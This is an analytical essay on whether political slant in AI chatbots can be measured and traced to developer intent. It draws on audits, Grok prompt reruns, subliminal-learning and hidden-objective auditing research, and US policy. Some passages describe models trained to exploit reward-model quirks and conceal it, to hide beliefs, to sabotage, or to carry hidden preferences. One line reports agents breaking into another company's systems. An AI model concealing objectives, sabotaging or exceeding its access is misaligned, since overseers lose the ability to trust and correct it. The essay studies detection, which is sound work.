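In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the Dartmouth and Stanford questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A Washington Post reporter scored the answers by hand. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that presented only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share was 50% for the sixth model, Arya, which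 comes from the right-wing social network Gab.

OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic replied that people don't normally use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. Thirty words leave little space for a second side, although 93% of Gemini's answers covered both. The test probably shows which side a model puts first when it has to be brief, which may not be what a user sees in a long conversation.

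Grok shows how much can depend on the audit.

| Source | Date | Result for Grok or xAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | May 2025 | Second-largest left slant of eight companies |
| Free Systems | Late summer 2025 | Most left-slanted of the major models |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | 96% even-handed |
| Forum AI's test | May 2026 | Biased answers leaned mainly right |
| Schaul | June 2026 | More left-only than right-only answers |

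*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Forum AI test used more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Changes to Grok over the year may explain some of the disagreement between the results, but the last two appeared only a month apart. Someone who had read only the May report might conclude that Elon Musk had got the chatbot he wanted, and someone who had read only the June report might conclude that he had failed, but both would be basing their conclusions on differences between questionnaires.

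### Who seems to be asking

Most audits send a question without information about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether that makes the question neutral in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user). They collected 30,990 responses from six models in April 2026, using three standard sets of political questions, and varied only what the asker revealed about themselves.

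Their main comparison used the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the six models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to 14–43%, so all six were closer to Republicans on most questions. Each model's share dropped by between 28 and 62 percentage points. A matching introduction from a progressive Democrat raised the share to 85–93%.

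On a finer measure of distance between answers, the conservative cue moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to the models already treating an anonymous asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models who was probably posing the questions, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time as the one the anonymous asker wanted to hear, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative.

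A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, as Grok's contradictory explanations of its "white genocide" replies showed. Part of the asymmetry may also arise because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of questions can't move much further left. Going by the midpoints of the ranges, each cue moved the models roughly three-fifths of the way to its limit, which was 100% for the progressive cue and zero for the conservative one.

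The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but argue that it can't explain the whole shift, because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. That pattern is weak evidence, since if every model obeyed an instruction to sound conservative, they would all end up with about the same slant, and those that started furthest left would have moved furthest.

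The title of the paper goes a little beyond its evidence. The answers hardly changed when the asker claimed to be a student doing civics homework. For an "ordinary American" or a retiree, they moved only slightly to the right, less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. So people who aren't researchers see the left lean too. The experiment does establish that a single score can't describe the answers that people with different politics receive.

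*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested 13 models with news items about 450 policy dilemmas, with or without a description of the user's political group and with or without a stated opinion. The description alone moved every model towards the view that model associated with the group. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, was among the most responsive to these descriptions, yet it moved away from opinions that users stated. An auditor who tested it only with stated opinions would have concluded that it was resistant to sycophancy.

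The labels also left fewer visible signs of slant than stated opinions did. When the model knew nothing about the user, judges found that 18% of answers treated one side as the only defensible one, compared with 30% when the model was given a label and 38% when it was given a stated opinion. A user whose profile mentions their politics may therefore get a slanted answer that still reads as balanced.

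This dependence on the asker makes a left lean harder to interpret as planned. A model that agrees with users once they say they are conservative would be a poor tool for an owner who wanted to convert conservatives. The pattern fits a company that trained its model to give answers people like and got political flattery as a side effect. But it also fits an owner who deliberately chose to please everyone, so an auditor who varies the asker learns more about who receives which slant than about why.

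### Identical answers from different systems

Two chatbots can give the same answers for different reasons, and there is a short proof that an auditor cannot always tell them apart, however many answers are collected. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) considers a company that leaves its model unchanged and adjusts the output while it runs.

A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If a word has probability P and the company wants it to have probability Q, the company can add log(Q ÷ P) to the word's score, which multiplies the probability by Q ÷ P and so changes it to Q. By doing this for every word, the company can produce any set of probabilities, as long as the original model gives some chance to every word the company wants to use.

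Suppose one company's model begins its answer about rent control with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. The company adds 0.34 to the score for "yes" and subtracts 0.51 from the score for "no", so the model now says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A second company's model learned the same 70–30 split from web text, and that company deploys it unchanged. Even after asking each chatbot the question a million times, an auditor could not tell from the answers which company had adjusted its model.

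Camargo's proof concerns where in a system a slant is located. Locating a slant doesn't show that anyone wanted it, and the same is true of the shifts that researchers traced to post-training in Chinese models. The proof also covers only the system's answers. Camargo notes that response times, access to word probabilities or controlled comparisons may reveal an adjustment.

A model's answers can also give no sign of its developer's intent, or a misleading one. Gab says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

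### From 10% to 59%

Several histories can produce the same answers without being equally likely. An auditor can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a finding should raise the probability that somebody intended the slant. The figures here are invented.

Suppose there are 1,000 chatbots, and in 100 of them somebody with control over the system intended a slant on rent control. The starting probability of intent is 10%. Suppose audits find a lean in 90% of the intended cases, since some attempts fail, and in 70% of the others, since data and raters often produce a lean that nobody intended. Suppose also that a sudden change confined to one topic appears in 20% of the intended cases and 2% of the others.

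| Chatbots | Intended | Not intended | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With a lean | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| With a lean and a sudden one-topic change | 18 | 12.6 | 59% |

Finding the lean raises the probability by only 2.5 percentage points, because a lean is nearly as common without intent as with it. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 90 to 70. If the rates were equal, the auditor would learn nothing about intent from finding a lean. Real audits of mainstream chatbots come close to that, because nearly all the chatbots lean the same way.

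The sudden change accounts for most of the increase in the probability of intent, but the 59% figure assumes that the lean and the sudden change are independent once we know whether there was intent. That could easily be false. Accidental leans may often arrive with a software update, in which case accidentally slanted chatbots would show sudden changes more often than accidentally balanced ones. If 5% of the accidentally slanted chatbots had a sudden one-topic change instead of 2%, the last row would have 31.5 unintended cases instead of 12.6, and the probability of intent would be 36%.

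The same mistake is easy to make with repeated audits. If ten organisations put much the same questions to a chatbot and all find the same lean, the reports after the first add almost no new evidence about intent. Someone who counted each report as fresh evidence would multiply the odds by 90/70 ten times and arrive at a 58% probability of intent.

The starting figure matters even more. With the original numbers, seeing both the lean and the sudden change would move somebody who began at 1% to 11.5%, somebody who began at 30% to 85%, and somebody who began at 50% to 93%. A company's critics and defenders can therefore look at the same audit, reason correctly and still disagree about whether the company intended the lean.

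A starting figure should come from evidence from outside the audit. It should be high for a Chinese model that refuses questions about Tiananmen, given China's rules on AI, and low for a mildly slanted model from a company that publishes even-handedness as a training goal and has no evident reason to want slant. Nobody can calculate the figure precisely, because nobody has a large collection of chatbots with known histories. The other rates in the example are guesses for the same reason.

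Sudden changes by themselves are common. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups to score 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Three changes in the services shifted the scores but left little or no trace on the screen. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgements changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor.

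Ordinary product changes could account for all three. So in the invented example, "confined to one topic" matters more than "sudden". A general update is likely to change answers on many subjects at once, while someone with a particular political aim may well change them on only one.

The Decoder drew this kind of inference from the Post's results. Grok leaned left on many topics but gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on trans rights, which matches Musk's public position, and The Decoder took this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than in the example because the Post had no earlier answer to compare with. The Decoder also picked out the topic after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find a match that arose by chance. If an owner has well-known views on ten of the topics in a test, and each has an independent 10% chance of producing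 a matching answer by accident, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Detecting a change

An auditor who wants to catch a sudden change needs to have been watching beforehand. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose from earlier work on identifying copied system prompts. It needs only the chatbot's answers:

1. Write a few open-ended questions on a sensitive topic, put each to the chatbot many times, and keep the answers as a baseline.
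2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average the numbers for each batch, and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the batches, many times over, and measure the similarity again after each shuffle.
5. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches as dissimilar as the real ones.

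If the chatbot hasn't changed, it shouldn't matter which batch an answer came from, so shuffling the answers between batches shows how much two batches would differ by chance alone.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on three models by changing the system prompt between batches. In one experiment, they gave the model a religious outlook. The test detected 73 of 77 changes in each of two OpenAI models and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm per model among 23 unchanged prompts. In another, they gave the model a belief in a political conspiracy theory, told it not to mention the belief, and asked only general political questions. The test detected all 62 changes in the OpenAI models and 61 in Claude. In a final trial, they added a conservative Christian outlook to the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4, and the test made no mistakes in 50 comparisons.

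These results are impressive for detecting a change, and the conspiracy experiment suggests that a company would struggle to hide a new instruction just by telling the model to be discreet. But in every comparison without a planted bias, the prompt stayed the same, so the experiments show only that the test can tell a changed prompt from an unchanged one. There is reason to doubt that it can also tell a political change from a harmless one, because Kröger and Barkett report that in the earlier work even typing errors in a system prompt could set off the test.

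Long-term monitoring adds false alarms. At a 5% threshold, an auditor who checks 20 topics every day should expect about one false alarm a day from a chatbot that never changes, unless they correct for the number of tests. The auditor's own procedure can also shift the scores. Vasilyev's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, most likely because the order of the questions changed each day.

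Companies can also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also criticises several studies of such drift for not stating how small a change they could detect. Without that figure, a finding of no change may only mean that the test was too coarse to detect one.

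Even a reliable alarm would sort the six rent-control histories badly by intent. It should go off if the owner in A gave the secret order after monitoring began, but not if the order dates from before the launch, because the slant is then part of the baseline. Planted web pages (F) could also set it off, although the company did nothing, and so could a new group of raters whose preferences nobody had noticed (C).

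An auditor can narrow down the possible causes by running the same test on other subjects and scoring which way the answers moved. If answers about rent control shifted towards tenants while answers about parking, schools and gardening did not change, a general update is a less likely cause. Even then, a company might have tilted the answers by mistake when it rewrote its instructions for housing questions in response to complaints about false statements on rent law.

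### Unequal treatment without a known purpose

Critics of a chatbot often fail to separate the claim that it treats the two sides differently from the claim that its developer wanted it to. An auditor can establish the unequal treatment from answers alone, by changing only the side in otherwise identical requests and repeating the comparison until chance is an implausible explanation. For example, an auditor might ask for 100 pairs of speeches about rent control, each with one speech for it and one against, and find that the speech in favour is fuller and better argued in 85 of the pairs. Because the requests differ only in the side they take, the side must account for the difference. As in Mr James's case, the auditor can make this comparison without knowing what anyone wanted.

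The finding depends on how well the requests are paired. Two requests can match in wording but differ in how much evidence supports them, so a less substantial speech may reflect weaker evidence. Graders can also disagree about the comparison, as Claude and GPT-5 did over answers that avoided the task. An auditor can deal with both problems by publishing the pairs and letting people from each side check them.

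Even carefully paired prompts can't show what a developer wanted. Llama 4's score of 66% in Anthropic's test is evidence that the model helped the two sides unequally, but it doesn't show which side the model helped less. The score is compatible with Meta correcting the left lean too little or too much, or caring less about balance than it claimed.

Outputs can still make one explanation of a developer's conduct more probable than another. Suppose the 85-to-15 gap appears only on rent control, persists no matter who seems to be asking, and began on 3 March. The raters' general politics would be a poor explanation, because they should affect answers to other housing questions too. The auditor still couldn't report that the company had tried to swing the vote, but she could report that the chatbot has given better help to one side of the rent-control campaign since 3 March, and ask the company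 what it changed that day.

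## What evidence beyond outputs can show intent?

If a company can explain what it changed in an AI system on a given date, somebody probably kept a record. The record might be an old version of the system prompt, a new guideline for raters, a note about training data or a message between two employees. Such records can reveal things that the system's answers can't, however many are examined, but they can also mislead.

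### An instruction and its author

A system prompt is the most direct evidence of intent, because its writer tells the model in plain words what to do. If the rent-control chatbot's prompt includes the line "present the measure favourably", the auditor doesn't have to infer an aim from the answers. The prompt's change history may also show when the line was added, who wrote it and who approved it.

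In the invented example of 1,000 chatbots, 18 intended cases and 12.6 unintended ones showed both a lean and a sudden change on one topic, so the probability of intent was 59%. Suppose auditors then read these chatbots' prompts and find an instruction to favour rent control in 60% of the intended cases and 1% of the unintended ones. An unintended case might contain this instruction if, for example, a manager added it to correct a lean *against* rent control and overshot. The instruction therefore appears in 10.8 intended cases and 0.126 unintended ones, so finding it raises the probability of intent to about 99%.

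The instruction also brings critics and defenders closer together. After seeing only the answers, someone who started at a 1% probability of intent would be at 11.5%, and someone who started at 50% would be at 93%. After also seeing the instruction, they would be at 89% and 99.9%.

These figures give the probability that *somebody* with control over the system intended the slant, and that person may not speak for the company. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's published prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Whoever wrote the line plainly meant to shield Musk and Trump. Babuschkin had an obvious reason to blame one employee, but a company that wanted to keep such an instruction secret would be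 unlikely to let users read the prompt.

A clean prompt is much weaker evidence than an incriminating one, because the slant may have entered in training, or the company may be adjusting the output in the way Camargo describes. Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. They can partly check this by using Kröger and Barkett's test for changes to look for shifts in the chatbot's behaviour on days when the company published no new prompt.

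### Rerunning Grok's old prompts

In 2025 the New York Times tested Grok under system prompts that xAI had published and used at different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok wouldn't answer without "neutral statistics". In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" in a reply that called right-wing violence more deadly, and he promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, which encouraged politically incorrect answers, Grok replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

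By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

Unlike an ordinary before-and-after audit, the reruns can show that the prompt changed the answers. If the reporters kept the underlying model and its settings the same, only the prompt differed, so it must have caused the change. xAI published the prompts as its own, so outsiders don't have to guess where the instructions came from.

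The evidence of an overall shift to the right is weaker. More than half of the 41 answers (at least 21) moved right, and a third (about 14) moved left. If each of these 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, 21 or more would have moved right about 16% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The true number may be higher than 21, however, and this calculation ignores how far each answer moved.

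The better evidence of purpose comes from Musk. He complained about an answer and promised to change it, his company changed the prompt, and the answer moved the way he wanted. In a July post he also said that Grok was too "woke" and that he was working on fixing it. That is enough to conclude that he wanted its political answers to move away from the left. He could still say that he was removing a slant rather than adding one, and the Free Systems audit from late that summer did find xAI's models the most left-slanted of the major models.

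Musk's general aim doesn't show that xAI wanted every change that followed. One of those changes was a leftward shift on abortion, which nobody trying to build a right-leaning chatbot would have ordered. The Decoder notes that a version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, and concludes that the public version's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. But those deliberate choices also produced "MechaHitler", which xAI apologised for.

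The wording of the prompts doesn't settle the question either. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The literal instruction applies to conservative and liberal outlets equally. Whoever wrote it may have expected it to work mainly against liberal outlets, but showing that would take records other than the prompt itself.

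### What a company says it wants

A published specification sets out how a company's model is supposed to behave, which limits the excuses the company can offer an auditor later. Suppose a company promises equally good help to both sides of a ballot measure on rent control. An auditor asks the model for 100 pairs of speeches, one for each side, and finds that the speech for rent control is better in 85 of them. Without the promise, the company could reply that it favours rent control and never pretended otherwise. Because it made the promise, the lean is either a fault or an aim the company is concealing. Users have a fair complaint in both cases, so the auditor can report the departure from the specification without knowing which it is.

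The company's response may help show whether a lean is a fault or a concealed aim. A company that finds a fault has reason to repair it or at least list it as a known defect. If the lean persists through three new releases while the company fixes similar problems on other topics, a concealed aim becomes more likely, though an unusually hard-to-fix fault would look the same.

The promise is hardly evidence of good faith, since an owner with a secret agenda would publish the same words as an honest one. A vague promise also rules out very little. If the specification requires balance only "where the evidence is balanced", the company can defend a 70–30 split by saying that the evidence favours rent control. The specification may not have influenced the model, because the people who trained it may have worked from another document.

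Besides the published specification, the document that shows a company's intent is often its instructions for raters. A guideline to mark down answers that are "unfair to tenants", with no equivalent for landlords, would be good evidence that the company meant to favor tenants. If the guideline conflicted with the published specification, it would be better evidence of what the company wanted, because the company paid people to apply it.

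Neutral rater instructions are weaker evidence of innocence, because the owner in history A could keep the instructions neutral and recruit raters from a tenants' network. An auditor should ask for the ratings too. Suppose the raters were told to judge only clarity and accuracy, but chose the pro-tenant answer in 65 of 100 pairs that outside judges considered equally good. The slant probably came from the raters, but the auditor would still need to know who hired them and why.

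### Data that looks innocent

Training data records can show what a company collected, what it removed and how it produced its example answers. If its list of blocked websites included every landlords' association in the city and no tenants' group, the company would need to explain why. The reason might be innocent, for instance if it bought the list from a spam filter supplier and never read it.

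Clean data doesn't rule out a planned slant, because a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
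2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. A person who read the whole training set would find only numbers.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it only when they trained the student model with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, one model's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, its answers mentioned them 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but only 12.9% with no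 system prompt.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) is less reassuring, because it reports the effect in all eight of its new training tasks. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a way to transfer a bias without data from a biased teacher, by selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset. A company could in principle slant a model by choosing among genuine ratings on other subjects, and each rating would look ordinary to an inspector.

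Tracing the preference back to particular examples is unreliable too. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour. The best worked well on one model's preference for dogs but less well on the same model's preference for elephants. A fourth method was more reliable overall, but it requires comparison teacher models with other preferences, which an investigator who doesn't know the hidden aim may not be able to get.

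These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, so we are extrapolating if we say that somebody could plant a view on rent control in the same way. If this is possible, it could also happen by accident, when a developer trains a new model on neutral-looking text from an older, slanted one. In either case, an auditor would learn more from the instruction to the teacher model, or the rule for choosing the ratings, than from the data alone.

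### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find an aim that a model has been trained to hide. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how they made such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of the reward models that score answers in training, such as higher scores for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. They then trained the model to exploit the quirks, and finally to conceal that it was doing so.

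Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through a programming interface, and it failed to find the objective.

This is good evidence that access helps, but only one team worked without it, and that team may just have been less skilled or less lucky. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended largely on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data. The agents are from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

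*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up, gives a more mixed picture. It built 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was scepticism towards particular AI regulations. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals.

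Tools that read a model's internals improved results for some models and worsened them for others. In one version of the anti-regulation model, conversation alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that identifies concepts active inside the model raised this to 8, and the text-continuation tool raised it to 15.

The two studies gave auditors different tools, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Sheshadri and colleagues did not let the investigator search the training data, one of the two most useful tools in the earlier exercise. So their results don't show that clever questioning can replace records.

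Auditors also have to avoid flagging harmless models. In a January 2026 test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, a person working with an AI auditor identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless ones. The test was easier because the three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage.

None of these exercises tested whether auditors can tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one. Researchers had planted every behaviour the auditors were looking for, so anything they found was intended. If the same auditors found a preference for Russia in a commercial model, it could have come from an order or from Russian state media in the web text used for training. A proper test would mix models slanted on purpose with models that had picked up an equally strong slant by accident, and ask the auditors to sort them.

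### Left and right inside a model

Some researchers look for political opinions inside the model. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, studied eight open models. They gave each model left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In the simplest of their three methods, they averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, for example from free markets towards economic equality.

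Researchers can measure where a new sentence falls along such a direction to predict whether the sentence leans left or right. They can also add the direction to the model's activations while it writes, which changes the leaning of the text it produces. Hu and colleagues found that both methods worked, using separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions.

This shows that the models represent political differences, as any model that can summarise a party manifesto must, but not that they favour one side. To test for that preference, a researcher might ask the rent-control chatbot neutral questions about housing and see whether its activations shift towards equality. If cancelling the shift also removed the slant from its answers, the researcher would have found the mechanism that produces the slant.

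The mechanism still wouldn't reveal the developer's purpose, because an owner who orders slanted training examples (A) and raters who unknowingly prefer one side (C) could push the same weights in the same direction. Hu and colleagues write of models' "internal intentions", which makes it easy to confuse a model's intent with its developer's. Even if a model has something like an intention, the developer may never have wanted it to have one.

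A model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In July 2025, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's views while working on a question about the Middle East. The Daily Herald reported that its reasoning included "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence". Somebody at xAI may have trained it to consult Musk's views, or it may have learned from ordinary text that he owns xAI and treated his views as relevant without anyone planning it.

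### Messages and witnesses

Internal messages can show the reason for a change, which technical records usually lack. They can also show when a company learned about an accidental slant, and so when it began to tolerate it. Dominion's lawyers used Fox News's messages in much the same way.

A company's internal messages are easy to misread, partly because opposing lawyers choose which ones the public sees. If an engineer writes "the boss will love this" after the chatbot praises rent control, he shows what he thinks the boss wants, but he may be wrong or joking. A reply from the boss asking for more of the same would be better evidence.

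Lawyers can normally demand messages only in a lawsuit that survives the early stages, and political slant by itself seldom gives anyone grounds to sue. A suit over something else, such as defamation or hiring, may uncover relevant messages by chance. If the parties settle first, the messages may never become public.

A whistleblower can describe an order that nobody wrote down, and the FCC accepts such testimony about news distortion. But most employees see only part of the process. A rater might truthfully say that her supervisor kept changing her scores to favour tenants, without knowing that the supervisor was trying to correct an earlier model's lean towards landlords. Whistleblowers may also have grievances or exaggerate their own importance. Often they help an auditor most by identifying which document to ask for.

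### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders have little access to any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, get access to training data, a model's internals or even basic documentation of how a company trained it. Developers decide how much access to give, even when the subject is much more serious than slant. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

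Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a training method, and the data may contain private information. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested when auditors need access to a model's internals. More queries and computing power helped more than access when estimating how differently small prediction models treated two groups. But access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. By analogy, an auditor can measure a model's slant from its outputs, but may need access to its internals if the company is trying to deceive her.

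Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law violates the company's right to free speech.

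In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he criticised xAI for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the parties were still filing briefs in July. That month the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law. It argued that courts should review laws requiring accurate information about commercial products less strictly than other restrictions on speech, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

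Even if California wins, auditors will learn little about intent from the summaries. They could learn from a high-level summary that a company used housing forums, but probably not that it had dropped the landlords' posts. The summary also wouldn't reveal a trait hidden in lists of numbers. The law covers data, so it wouldn't apply to an order in a system prompt or a rater guideline. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish these prompts and guidelines, apart from the disclosures that US federal agencies require of their vendors.

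As auditors rely more on records, companies have more reason not to create them. An owner who expects an inspection can tell staff aloud to slant the system, or hire people who will do it without being told. A search that finds no instruction is then weaker evidence against intent. In the invented example, if 60% of cases of intentional slant left a recorded instruction, finding none would lower the probability of intent from 59% to 37%. If owners became more careful and only 5% of those cases left one, finding none would lower it only to 58%.

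## Should rules on AI slant turn on intent, effect or disclosure?

Companies hold most of the records that could show why a chatbot leans, and they can avoid creating more. A government that bans only intended slant will therefore have trouble enforcing the ban. It could instead judge a system by its answers or by their effects on people, or it could allow slant as long as companies disclose it to users. American and European officials have written rules that mix these approaches, and which of the six rent-control companies would violate a given rule can depend on a few words in it.

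### "Intentionally encode"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy, but doesn't cover chatbots sold to the public. The first principle requires models to be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, and contains no reference to intent. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in what the models write unless those judgements are "prompted by" or "readily accessible" to the user.

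The word "intentionally" exempts a developer whose model picked up its lean from web text (D) or from raters whose preferences nobody noticed (C). The phrase "prompted by" allows a campaigner to ask for a one-sided speech. "Readily accessible" seems to exempt the company that published its stance (B), although the demand for neutral tools suggests otherwise. The lenient reading is probably right, because the order also requires the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

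The order doesn't define "intentionally", so it is unclear how it applies to a company that finds a lean and leaves it in place (E). People don't normally call that "encoding" a lean. A company comes closer to encoding one if it trains its next model on the same data, knowing that the lean will result. Under the Model Penal Code, though, that company would still be acting knowingly rather than purposely.

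The order's first example doesn't fit easily with its wording on intent. It describes a major AI model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures because its training put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google therefore encoded a judgement on purpose but didn't intend the false pictures that resulted. The truthfulness principle would cover those pictures without anyone having to decide whether the slant was intentional.

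In December 2025 Russell Vought, the head of the White House budget office, told agencies how to carry out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask, but don't have to, about system prompts, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules, which would include China's censorship rules and a US state's AI law. Vought also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, when they can practicably avoid it.

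An agency loses little evidence of intent by not having the weights, since a mechanism inside a model doesn't show who wanted it there. A bigger gap is that Vought's lists omit rater guidelines and internal messages, which are better evidence of purpose. The documents also go to the agency, while the order's exception concerns what the end user can readily see. A federal employee who asks the chatbot about housing policy may never see the specification that her procurement office has on file.

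Although the order bans intentional slant, intent may hardly matter in practice. Vought wants contracts to let an agency end the deal if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system. A vendor that fixes a slanted answer when an agency complains will probably keep its contract, even if it planned the slant. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on documents, complaints and the vendor's willingness to make changes. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

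### Steering, whatever the motive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy for all companies that market AI systems. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). In its press release, the FTC (2026) described the problem as companies distorting their systems' outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives".

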